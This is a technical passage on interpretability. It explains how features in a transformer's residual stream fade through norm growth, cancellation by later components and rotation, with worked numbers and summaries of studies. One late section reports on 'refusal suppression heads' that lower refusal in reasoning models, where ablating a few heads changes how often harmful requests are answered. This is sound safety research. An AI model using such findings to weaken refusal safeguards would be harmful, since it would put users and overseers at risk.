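The table below adds norm terms to the running example. Each component's raw part is its score along $u$ multiplied by 0.01875, the average of $1/N$ at the two depths. Its norm part is a share of −0.0625 proportional to its norm term. This split is a convention, because $1/N$ is not linear in the squared norm, but it keeps the total exact.

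| Component | Score along $u$ | Share of the 4,800 | Raw part of change in $q$ | Norm part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −5 | 250 | −0.094 | −0.003 | −0.097 |
| Head 2 | +1 | 310 | +0.019 | −0.004 | +0.015 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 900 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| MLP 1 | −2 | 340 | −0.038 | −0.004 | −0.042 |
| MLP 2 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | −0.039 | −0.039 |
| Sum | −6 | 4,800 | −0.1125 | −0.0625 | −0.175 |

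MLP 2 wrote nothing along the feature direction, so its direct feature attribution is zero. But it added so much in other directions that it lowered the normalised projection almost as much as MLP 1, which wrote 2 units against the feature.

A component can have a large norm part without attenuating the feature. Suppose a component adds half of the current stream back into it. The norm goes from 40 to 60 and the projection from 8 to 12, so $q$ stays at 0.20. The component's raw part is +0.083 and its norm part is −0.083, which sum to zero. Ranking components by norm growth alone would therefore wrongly identify this one as a source of attenuation.

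According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), layer updates are nearly orthogonal to the residual stream in the middle layers and align increasingly with it in later layers. Part of the late growth therefore scales up features already in the stream.

The shared norm also makes ablation results harder to interpret. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing a single last-layer head can cut the norm by around 5%, which strengthens every remaining feature by about as much and masks part of the effect of removing the head.

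### How fast the norm grows

If each layer added an independent vector of length 1, the norm after $L$ layers would be about $\sqrt{L}$, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* shows. Doubling the norm would then take four times as many layers, such as going from layer 10 to layer 40. The norm grows faster when layer outputs partly align with the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) notes that the norm can grow about linearly with depth early in training, when layer outputs point in roughly the same direction as the original embedding.

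The residual stream norm can grow faster still in trained models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it rises by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, excluding the first token. This compounds to a 3.7-fold increase over 30 layers, so if a feature's raw projection stays constant, a normalised projection of 0.20 falls to about 0.05. Much of the growth seems to come from the weights. The attention heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 receive random inputs of a fixed size, their outputs also grow by about 4.5% per layer.

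The pattern varies. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the norm of the residual stream grew rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, while the outputs of its layers grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, a layer's contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. They give as one reason that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages later layers from producing outputs that grow as fast as the stream. They measured this on ten maths problems, with secondary results on other Llama and Qwen models.

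The stream's growth also depends on where normalisation is placed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with different placements. When only the inputs to each block were normalised, the variance of the stream's coordinates grew exponentially with depth as training progressed. When the outputs were normalised too, as in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, it grew roughly linearly. The norm is proportional to the square root of the variance, so if the variance starts near zero, linear growth multiplies the norm by only 1.3 between layers 15 and 25, compared with about 1.55 if the norm grows 4.5% per layer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the variance can grow at most quadratically with depth in models with normalised outputs. No such bound holds when only the inputs are normalised.

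Attenuation can also show up in the raw projection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the norm steady by dividing the running sum by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. The update is then

$$x_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\;h_n ,$$

where $h_n$ is the output of sublayer $n$. Between sublayers 16 and 64, an untouched projection halves although no component writes against it. A plain ledger for this model would fail its closing check. It needs an extra term for the rescaling, and that term belongs with attenuation, not cancellation.

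### Is overshadowing easier than cancelling?

One explanation for the exponential growth in GPT-2 XL, the overshadowing hypothesis, is that it makes old content small relative to the rest of the stream. A component that cancels a feature has to match its raw projection, but it reads only the normalised stream, where a projection of 8 in a stream of norm 40 is the same as a projection of 16 in a stream of norm 80. On this view, accurate deletion is hard, and it works better to make each new write about 4.5% larger.

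Overshadowing a feature takes much more new content than cancelling it, though. To bring $q$ in the running example from 0.20 to 0.025 by growth alone, the norm would have to rise from 40 to 320. That takes about 317 units of new content at right angles to the stream, while a cancelling write of about 7 units has the same effect. Growth also reduces $q$ for every other feature by the same factor, so the model would have to amplify any feature it still uses.

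Cancellation is harder when the norm is less predictable. If a head has learned to write the amount that cancels a feature at a typical norm, and the actual norm is 8% higher or lower, the head undershoots or overshoots by roughly 8% of the projection. Aparin and Gaintseva report a figure of 8% for last prompt tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a fixed rule could typically remove more than nine tenths of a feature at those positions. In Gemma-2-9B-it, where the same figure is 53%, a fixed rule would do much worse.

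Later measurements show that models do write against existing content. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in five of seven model families, and Csordás and colleagues found that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tends to erase the stream. There was already a hint of this in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, where the stream's norm falls in the later layers, which can happen only if some writes oppose the stream.

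So the general claim that normalisation makes cancellation impractical does not hold. The hypothesis may still describe GPT-2, one of the two families where Patrawala and colleagues did not find the reversal between adjacent layers. Even in GPT-2, the growth of the norm is much better established than the reason for it. Because neither mechanism can be assumed, the two-part split has to be computed for the model and feature being diagnosed.

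### How far back a layer can read

If old content fades steadily, a layer might be able to ignore outputs from more than some number of layers back. One can test this idea, called the effective layer horizon, by giving each sublayer only the outputs of the previous $k$ layers instead of the full stream and measuring how the loss changes.

In GPT-2 XL, the loss falls from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons towards the normal value of 3.14 as $k$ increases, with the steepest drop between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 Small, with only 12 layers, seems too shallow to show a horizon. At 4.5% growth per layer, outputs from 10 to 25 layers back have shrunk by a factor of 1.6 to 3 relative to the stream, but restoring them still lowers the loss a great deal, so attenuation on this scale evidently doesn't stop later layers from using a feature.

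The test is confounded. With a horizon of 25, the first 25 layers still read everything they normally would, so the loss would improve with $k$ even if distance made no difference. Truncating the stream also changes its norm, which alters the strength of everything that remains. The results therefore don't establish a clear cut-off depth for a feature.

Csordás and colleagues ran a more targeted test on Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a later layer, without passing the change on, and measured how much the later layer's own output changed. The strongest effects were not always between nearby layers, so some layers evidently read specific content from much earlier in the network, despite the average trend. Skipping a whole layer in the second half of the network changed later computations much less than skipping one in the first half. This fits with late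 layers' writes being small relative to the stream, but it could also mean that late layers mostly adjust the output and write little that other layers use.

### Whether attenuated features stay readable

To test how much concept information depends on the norm, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on four datasets and seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One set of probes used the raw states, another used the same states scaled to unit length, and a third used only the norm. Across layers, the first two sets had nearly the same accuracy, while the norm-only probes performed close to chance.

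This agreement is unsurprising for most of the Llama and Qwen models, because their norms at a given layer and position vary very little. Scaling to unit length is then almost the same as dividing by a constant, which a retrained linear probe can undo with larger weights. The Gemma result is more informative because Gemma's norms vary widely and the unit-length probes still match the raw ones.

The comparison supports the idea that attenuation leaves a feature readable, but doesn't test it directly. Aparin and Gaintseva trained separate probes at each layer and did not follow a single feature as its share of the stream fell. A probe carried over from an earlier layer can fail where a new one succeeds. Suppose a probe is applied to unit-length states and its threshold is 0.10, halfway between the feature's projection of 0.20 and the baseline of 0. Once the norm has doubled, the projection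 of an untouched feature falls to 0.10, which is exactly the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 fixes this without changing the probe's direction. On the raw stream, the projection would still be 8, and the probe would need no adjustment.

New variation along $u$ can make an attenuated feature unreadable. If the stream's norm grows from 40 to 80 through writes at right angles to it, those writes have a combined norm of about 69. Spread in random directions over 4,096 dimensions, they add a standard deviation of about 1.1 to the projection. An untouched projection of 8 stands out clearly from this variation, but the projection of 2 left in the running example is less than two standard deviations from the baseline, so a probe would make frequent errors even with the best threshold. Real writes are not random, and a layer that writes a related feature could add far more variation along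 $u$ than this estimate. The spread of projections at the later depth on inputs without the feature gives the actual variation.

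## Cancellation by components that write against the feature

In the running example, head 1 wrote −5 along the feature direction $u$ and MLP 1 wrote −2. Scores from one input are weak evidence that these two components removed most of the feature, because a head may write −5 along $u$ on every input, whether or not the feature is present. A component that cancels the feature writes against it consistently, and does so more strongly when more of the feature is present.

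### Removal and constant push

To check for this, we need many inputs across which the feature's strength varies. Suppose an early component writes the feature with a score between 2 and 8, and consider two possible later components, A and B.

| Input | Early write | Write of A | Left after A | Write of B | Left after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 | −5 | −1 |
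| 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | −8 | 0 | −5 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

A and B have the same average score, so a ledger averaged over inputs cannot distinguish them. After A, all four inputs have projection 0, so the feature's strength can no longer be read along $u$. B shifts every projection down by 5 without removing the feature. Neighbouring inputs are still 2 units apart, and a probe works as well as before once its threshold is lowered by 5.

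A regression distinguishes the two. With $p$ for the writer's score on an input and $c$ for the later component's score, we fit

$$c = \alpha + s\,p + \text{error}, \qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} .$$

A slope $s$ near −1 means removal, as for A, and a slope near 0 means a constant push, as for B. For slopes in between, a fraction $1+s$ of the writer's variation survives. If a component pushes equally hard on inputs without the feature, the baseline subtraction described earlier takes that push out of its score.

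Slopes add up across components just as scores do. If the scores in the running example grew in proportion to the feature, head 1 would have a slope of −5/8, MLP 1 −2/8 and head 2 +1/8. These sum to −6/8, which leaves the 2/8 of the feature that we measured. Several components can therefore remove a feature completely even if none has a slope near −1.

The choice of horizontal axis matters when more than one component writes the feature. If two heads always write equal amounts and a third removes both, regressing the third head's contribution on that of just one writer gives a slope of −2. Regressing on the stream's projection just before the cancelling component's layer is safer because that projection includes every earlier write.

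Even a slope of exactly −1 shows only correlation. Two heads might respond to the same word, one adding 5 along $u$ and the other subtracting 5, without either reading the other's output. To rule this out, a researcher has to remove the writer's output from the canceller's input and check whether the negative write disappears.

Some papers use "cancellation" for a different effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that the surrounding parts of a layer cancel much of an MLP's effect on how strongly each input token contributes. One reason is that the vector passing around the MLP is more than twice as long as the MLP's output in most layers of BERT and GPT-2. This is closer to attenuation, because the MLP's output is small relative to the rest of the stream and no component writes against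 it.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak and colleagues looked for components that write a feature and components that cancel it in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers, eight attention heads in the relevant layer, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They posted the study in 2023 and published it at a workshop in November 2024. It is still the clearest worked example of cancellation because it includes both the measurement and the causal test.

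Their measure is the projection ratio. For two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which gives the proportion of $b$ present in $a$. This is the dot product from the ledger with the writer's own output as the direction, divided by the length of that output. A ratio of 1 means that the stream contains the whole write, 0 means that it contains none of it, and a component with a ratio of −0.2 removes a fifth of it. The direction changes from token to token, because it is whatever the writer wrote there. The ratio therefore follows the output of one component, which may or may not correspond to a feature that anyone can name.

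In a test that tracked every component's output through the later layers on 300 random samples of the model's training data, head 2 of layer 0 stood out. The projection of the residual stream onto this head's output, divided by the size of that output, was near 0 before the head wrote and about 1 afterwards. This ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell close to 0 when the attention heads of layer 2 wrote. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the output.

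The combined ratio varies widely around this median. Its quartiles are −1.128 and −0.700, so in a quarter of cases the six heads removed less than 70%, and in another quarter they overshot by at least 13%, leaving the stream pointing slightly the other way. In an earlier version of the paper, Janiak and colleagues attributed most of the variation to the token's position in the text and little to which text it was.

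Erasure by attention heads should depend somewhat on position, because a head writes a weighted average of what it reads at several positions. It accurately removes the content at the position it writes to only if it attends there or to positions with similar content. According to the earlier version, the head whose output is erased resembles one that carries positional information, although its function is not entirely clear. If it does carry positional information, nearby tokens probably hold similar vectors, which would make erasure easier.

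The published paper describes the ratio for the erasing heads inconsistently. The methods section sets $a$ to the output of the writing component and $b$ to the outputs of the others, which would mean dividing by the squared length of the eraser's output. A footnote describes the 90.7% figure as the ratio of the erasing heads' summed output to the writer's output, which would mean dividing by the squared length of the writer's output.

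If the writer adds (4, 0) and an eraser adds (−3, 6), their dot product is −12. Dividing by the writer's squared length, 16, gives −0.75, which means the eraser removed 75% of the write. Dividing instead by the eraser's squared length, 45, gives −0.27, which depends on how much unrelated content the eraser also wrote.

The footnote must be the correct description, because only dividing by the writer's squared length gives a percentage of the writer's output and makes the ratios of several heads add up to the ratio of their sum. According to the earlier version, $b$ is also always the writer's output in these measurements. The numbers fit too, since 1 minus 0.907 is about 0.09, which is close to the 0.12 that remained in the stream after layer 2's attention.

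For the causal test, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the writer's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads, which determine what a head copies from each position it attends to. The heads' attention weights did not change, and every other component still received the normal stream. After layer 2's attention, 0.91 of the writer's output remained, compared with 0.12 in the normal run, and the median ratio of each erasing head moved close to zero. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path, so the heads mostly read the writer's output and write its negative. The ratio still fell somewhat in layer 3 of the patched run, so later components also seem to contribute to the erasure.

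The erasure also makes direct logit attribution misleading. The writer's output happens to align with the output vectors of certain tokens, among them " bottom" and " Church", so the head appears to raise those tokens' logits. Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts on which the model's top prediction is one of these tokens, such as a sentence about a cupboard that ends "either on the top or on the". They fed the head 300 unrelated texts in place of each prompt. Its apparent contribution hardly changed, although a head that helped to predict "bottom" would have to depend on the text about the cupboard. Four other heads with high scores on the same prompts lost much of their apparent contribution when they were fed unrelated texts.

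They also scored the writer and the erasing heads on 30 samples by their effect on the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at each position. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that disappears when the writer's output is hidden. The two scores had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the writer's apparent contribution.

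This slope is well short of −1, and the scatter around the line is considerable. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the variance of what remains, relative to the variance of the writer's contribution, is

$$1 + 2s + \frac{s^2}{r^2} = 1 - 1.226 + 0.763 \approx 0.54 .$$

The combined contribution of the writer and erasers therefore varies about 73% as much as the writer's alone. Erasure is much less complete along the directions that separate likely next tokens than along the writer's own output, where the median erasure was 90.7%.

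Isolating the part of the heads' output that depends on the writer made the correlation much stronger. In the earlier version, Janiak and colleagues used the full output of the same heads and found a correlation of only −0.159. The full output also includes contributions unrelated to the writer, which obscure the relationship. A weak slope between raw scores is therefore poor evidence against cancellation, and the patched run is worth the extra effort.

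All of this concerns one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues' definition of erasure also includes a middle step, in which other components use the information before it disappears, but the study does not identify those components.

### Exact erasure

A layer can in principle do better than 90.7%. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer layer can erase a stored vector exactly. The paper studies looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. Values left over from one pass would interfere with the next, so the paper's constructions must reset parts of the residual stream to zero.

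Their simplest result covers a vector of length 1 stored in a known set of coordinates. An MLP reads those coordinates and writes their negatives. Although the MLP uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, two neurons can negate any number, because $-x = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

The length matters because the layer reads a normalised copy. A stored vector of length 3 has length 1 after normalisation, so a layer that merely negated its input would remove only a third of the stored vector. For such cases, Merrill and Sabharwal use a different construction. If a layer has written a vector $\delta$ into previously empty coordinates, a later layer can cancel it by being an exact copy of that layer with the output signs flipped. The later layer does not read the coordinates that hold $\delta$, so it receives the same input as the original layer, computes the same $\delta$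 and writes $-\delta$.

Both proofs assume that each layer has a mask that selects which coordinates it reads before normalising, and an idealised attention that spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions. Ordinary models normalise the whole stream at once, so a fixed rule for cancelling a vector is less accurate when the stream's norm is harder to predict. The lemmas show that addition and normalisation do not rule out exact removal. Experiments have to show whether training produces anything like it, and the erasure in GELU-4L is only approximate.

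### Copy suppression

Cancellation can also be part of how a model computes its answer. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that the next word is "love", because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

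The feature here is the prediction of a particular token, and $u$ is that token's output vector. The head writes against $u$, but its output depends on the feature in a different way than in GELU-4L. The head's output comes from the earlier occurrence of the word, and the current prediction affects the query, which sets how strongly the head attends to that occurrence.

This affects the slope test. Attention weights cannot exceed 1, so the negative write has a ceiling and need not be linear in the strength of the prediction. Hiding the prediction from the head's value input, as in the GELU-4L experiment, would also miss most of the effect, so the patch has to go into the query.

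McDougall and colleagues checked the mechanism in the weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7%, the head matches a predicted token to its own earlier occurrence more strongly than to any other token. They then replaced the head with a simplified version that kept only negative writes along the output vector of each attended token, and only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, averaged over ordinary web text.

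Overall, the head lowers the model's loss. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Such heads may form during training to curb overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier heads. The calibration result is compatible with both explanations, and McDougall and colleagues do not claim to know why the heads form. The head also contributes to self-repair, because it has nothing to suppress once an ablation removes the component that predicted the repeated word.

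The same test identified two heads in GPT-2 Medium most clearly, and both were among the model's three most negative heads on a related task. McDougall and colleagues found weaker instances in Pythia models.

Indirect object identification is a standard test case for this work. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is Mary, the name that appears once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reduces the computation to a one-layer model with two heads. One head writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other writes roughly the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, so the incorrect name largely cancels and the correct one doubles. Measuring each head's contribution along the incorrect name's direction would show one head writing the name and the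 other removing about the same amount, and the model gets the answer through this cancellation.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed this behaviour through the training of three Pythia models. Early in training, all three preferred the wrong name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names 31.7% of the time, while its general prediction loss was still improving. Some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing what those heads wrote with an average from prompts without a repeated name increased the preference for the correct name.

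The canceller came later. Dahiya and Blondin identified the head whose replacement hurt the finished model most, and traced it backwards.

| Pythia 160M | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Score along that name's output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000, lowest accuracy | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The head's growing negative score does not show that it caused the recovery, but transplanting the head tests this. Copying its final parameters into the early model, with everything else unchanged, raised the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410-million and 1-billion models, the transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap, respectively. Transplanting one cancelling head was enough to reverse the wrong preference on average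 in all three early models. Other components still account for much of the final performance, since the finished models chose correctly between 78% and 99% of the time without the head.

A strong negative entry doesn't show that the component is removing a feature the model no longer uses, or that the model would do better without that component.

### Writers and cancellers in in-context learning

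Cancellers can also work against the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work had found heads whose combined output, called a function vector, can make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without examples in the prompt. Among candidate heads of this kind, Wang found some that push towards the correct answer and others that push away from it.

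Each prompt contains four examples and a query. An example is a pair of numbers from 0 to 7 with a label, such as "3,5,A", and a hidden rule determines the labels. In the family of tasks Wang calls hierarchical, the rule might be that the two numbers add up to more than 7, or that they are equal. In the modular family, the rule is that their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The two families and three Pythia models (410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters) give six settings. Wang measured how strongly a model favours the correct label as the log-probability of that label minus that of the other, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

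Wang selected the heads in two stages. He scored every head by direct logit attribution on 192 prompts, then subtracted the head's average score when the labels in the examples were shuffled. This removes any contribution that does not depend on the labels. He kept the heads that passed a significance test and those with the largest uncorrected scores, which gave 20 to 30 candidates per setting.

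The second stage used 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. For each head, Wang intervened on its direct route to the output and measured

$$d_h = \text{average of}\;\; \frac{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}} ,$$

where $R$ is the preference for the correct label. The denominator is the full effect of changing the rule, and he kept only pairs in which it exceeded 0.5 nats, between 96 and 121 per setting. Heads that passed a further significance test counted as writers if $d_h$ was at least 0.05 and as cancellers if it was at most −0.05. Across the six settings this gave 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments. The number of distinct heads is smaller, because some appear in both families.

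Wang then fixed these roles and removed each group on 500 new prompts per setting, replacing the heads' outputs with zero.

| Setting | Change without writers (nats) | Change without cancellers (nats) | Change without both (nats) | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
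| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised the preference for the correct label in every setting and improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing both groups from the 410-million-parameter model on the hierarchical task (first row) had no effect on average, so someone who tested the fourteen heads only as one group would have concluded that they did not matter. But when Wang replaced both groups' outputs with their averages over the task instead of with zeros, the preference in the same setting fell by 0.17 nats.

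The accuracy figures call for more caution than the changes in preference, because these models are poor at the tasks. If the numbers and rules are drawn evenly and one label always means that the rule is met, always giving the other label would score about 61% on the hierarchical tasks and 71% on the modular ones. No model does better than that before the intervention. Part of the gain in accuracy might therefore come from a shift towards the more common label, which would fit some of the other results. Removing both groups from the 410-million model on the modular task raised accuracy to 64.0% even though the average preference for the correct label fell, and replacing the writers with their averages improved accuracy in all three modular settings. This problem affects the paired stage less, because that stage compares the same query under two different rules.

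Wang's cancellers oppose the correct answer, but that does not show that they erase what the writers wrote. In four of the 27 cases, the canceller has no writer in an earlier layer to read. In the other cases, unlike in the GELU-4L study, the experiments do not hide the writers' output from the cancellers, so both groups may be responding to the same examples, with the writers promoting the correct answer and the cancellers opposing it.

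Wang shows that the negative contribution of the strongest cancellers depends largely on which values they attend to, rather than being a constant push. When he kept the attention weights fixed but shuffled the values across positions, the canceller with the most negative average score in each setting lost between 52% and 83% of its negative contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, that canceller is head 4 of layer 11, and nearly all of its negative contribution comes from the labels in the examples.

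The roles also change with the task. The groups kept their signs when Wang swapped the two rule families, but not always on word tasks in the 410-million-parameter model. Removing the cancellers identified on the hierarchical task lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56 nats, so that group supports the right answer on antonyms. On questions about capital cities, the group was suppressive again. Head 4 of layer 11 slightly helped with antonyms and had almost no effect on capitals. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does to a given direction on a given task, and a list of cancellers from one task can't be used for another without checking.

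Attribution needs to keep the sign of each head's effect, because ranking heads by effect size alone can miss most of the writers or most of the cancellers. Wang's ranking of the twenty largest effects per setting recovered 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers on the hierarchical tasks. On the modular tasks, it recovered 16 of 27 writers but only 1 of 13 cancellers.

### A fall across token positions

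The same kind of scoring can help when a feature fades across tokens instead of across layers. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict whether a model will refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score on harmful requests rose during the reasoning and levelled off, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. The models had evidently represented the request as harmful, but a probe that read only the final token would have missed this.

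To find the cause, Yin and colleagues applied the last-layer probe to each head's write at the position of the drop. A small fraction of heads had strongly negative scores, and they call these refusal suppression heads.

Using one probe for all layers follows the rule that a ledger needs a single fixed direction. But the probe represents refusal as it appears at the end of the network. If a later component erases or redirects what an early head wrote, the early head's score still counts the full write, as happened with the logit scores in GELU-4L. Yin and colleagues also add the probe's bias to every head's score, so a head that writes nothing gets a score equal to the bias instead of zero. The scores add up to the probe's output only after the bias is subtracted from each one.

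There is a more basic limitation. The scores describe one position, while the drop is a difference between two. With $t$ for a token on the plateau and $t'$ for one after the drop, the change in the last-layer projection is

$$u\cdot x^{(t')} - u\cdot x^{(t)} \;=\; \sum_i \Big(u\cdot w_i^{(t')} - u\cdot w_i^{(t)}\Big) + \text{the difference between the embeddings' projections}.$$

A head that writes −3 at both positions contributes nothing to the drop, because its contribution doesn't change. A head that writes +4 on the plateau and 0 afterwards accounts for 4 units of the drop, but this would be gating rather than cancellation, since the head never writes against refusal. Comparing each head's contribution at the two positions would show how much of the drop is cancellation. The comparison should also include the MLPs, since Yin and colleagues concentrate on attention heads.

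The ablation adds evidence that the negative heads affect behaviour. When Yin and colleagues zeroed the outputs of about 3% of heads, rescaling to keep the overall size stable, the models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Before the ablation, two of the models had answered about a third on one standard benchmark. Removing about 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. This shows that the heads suppress refusal in the intact model, but not that they do so by reading the refusal feature and writing its negative, because removing heads that promote compliance for some other reason would give the same result. Hiding the refusal direction from these heads' inputs and checking whether their negative writes shrink would distinguish these explanations.

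## Rotation of the feature into another direction

Head 1 and MLP 1 account for the drop in projection onto $u$ in the running example, but their negative scores are consistent with both cancellation and rotation. Scores along $u$ cannot distinguish the two because they show only the removal, and anything a component writes orthogonal to $u$ scores exactly zero.

If the feature turns gradually, even its removal from the original direction $u$ is hard to see at first. When a feature of size $p$ turns through an angle $\theta$ and keeps its size, the writes along $u$ sum to $-p(1-\cos\theta)$ and those at right angles to $u$ sum to $p\sin\theta$. For a feature of size 8 and a turn of 29°, the projection onto $u$ falls by only 1, while the writes at right angles to $u$ sum to 3.9.

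### Re-estimating the direction at the later depth

The remedy is to estimate the direction again at the later depth, from the same labelled inputs, and then attribute writes along the part of the new direction that is orthogonal to the old one. With $u'$ for the new unit vector and $c = u\cdot u'$ for its cosine with the old one, that part is

$$u_\perp = \frac{u' - c\,u}{\sqrt{1-c^2}} .$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0.3 in the running example, and that the late state projects 2 onto $u$, as before, and 7 onto $u_\perp$. The new direction then reads

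$$u'\cdot x_b = 0.3\times 2 + 0.954\times 7 \approx 7.3 .$$

A new probe would therefore recover most of the original 8 at a depth where the old probe measures 2. The table shows one set of writes that would produce this difference.

| | Along $u$ | Along $u_\perp$ | Along $u'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state | 8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Head 1 | −5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | +1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Head 3 | 0 | +6 | +5.7 |
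| MLP 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| MLP 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late state | 2 | 7 | 7.3 |

Head 3, which had a zero in the first ledger, wrote six of the seven new units. The last column is less useful for finding such components because $u'$ still overlaps with $u$. In that column, MLP 1 scores −0.6 although it wrote nothing along the new part, and the early state scores 2.4 although no component had yet written along the new part.

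The feature has attenuated as well as rotated. With the norm growth included, its normalised projection along $u'$ is 7.3/80, or about 0.09, compared with 0.20 along $u$ at the earlier depth.

The early state's score along $u_\perp$ needs checking. Had it been 7 already, no component would have moved anything. The stream would have held the feature along both directions from the start, and the new probe would simply have switched to the copy that survived. For directions computed from class means, the starting score is zero by construction. With $\Delta\mu$ for the mean difference and $\Delta w_i$ for the same difference in component $i$'s write,

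$$\Delta\mu_b = \Delta\mu_a + \sum_i \Delta w_i .$$

When $u$ points along $\Delta\mu_a$, the early difference has no part along $u_\perp$, so the writes account for all of the later one.

A new direction also needs to be tested on inputs that were not used to estimate it. A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional stream can usually fit any labelling of a few thousand examples, so it would appear to find a rotated feature even where none exists. If no new probe works on held-out inputs, the feature probably has not rotated into another linearly readable direction.

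### Orthogonal to the feature or to the stream

Several studies compare a component's write with the whole residual stream instead of with a feature direction, which can give a very different result. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the feature direction is (1, 0), the write (−2, 1.5) is orthogonal to the state, since $-6 + 6 = 0$, but it cuts the feature's projection from 3 to 1. The write (0, 3) has a cosine of 0.8 with the state, but it leaves the feature's projection at 3 and lowers the normalised projection from 0.60 to 0.39.

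A feature usually makes up a small part of the stream, so its removal is hard to see in such comparisons. In the running example, the feature has a projection of 8 in a stream of norm 40. A component that wrote only $-8u$ would erase the feature completely, but the cosine between that write and the stream would be only −0.2, and about 96% of the write's squared length would be orthogonal to the stream. In general, the cosine for a write that exactly erases the feature is $-q$, where $q$ is the normalised projection.

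Csordás and colleagues used this kind of comparison on Llama 3.1 70B. They interpret a cosine near zero between a layer's write and the stream as a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing, and a positive one as strengthening. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and largely negative in the rest of the first half. It switches sharply to positive around the middle of the network, at about the depth where the relative size of the writes drops.

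The paper gives two caveats. Models probably store many features in non-orthogonal directions, so the interpretation may not fully carry over to real networks. And if a layer writes something new while also erasing or strengthening, the new feature does not show up in the cosine. For example, the write (−2, 1.5) has a cosine of zero even though it includes both a removal and an addition. The pattern in Llama 3.1 70B is good evidence about the stream as a whole, but a particular feature can vanish in the strengthening half or grow in the erasing half.

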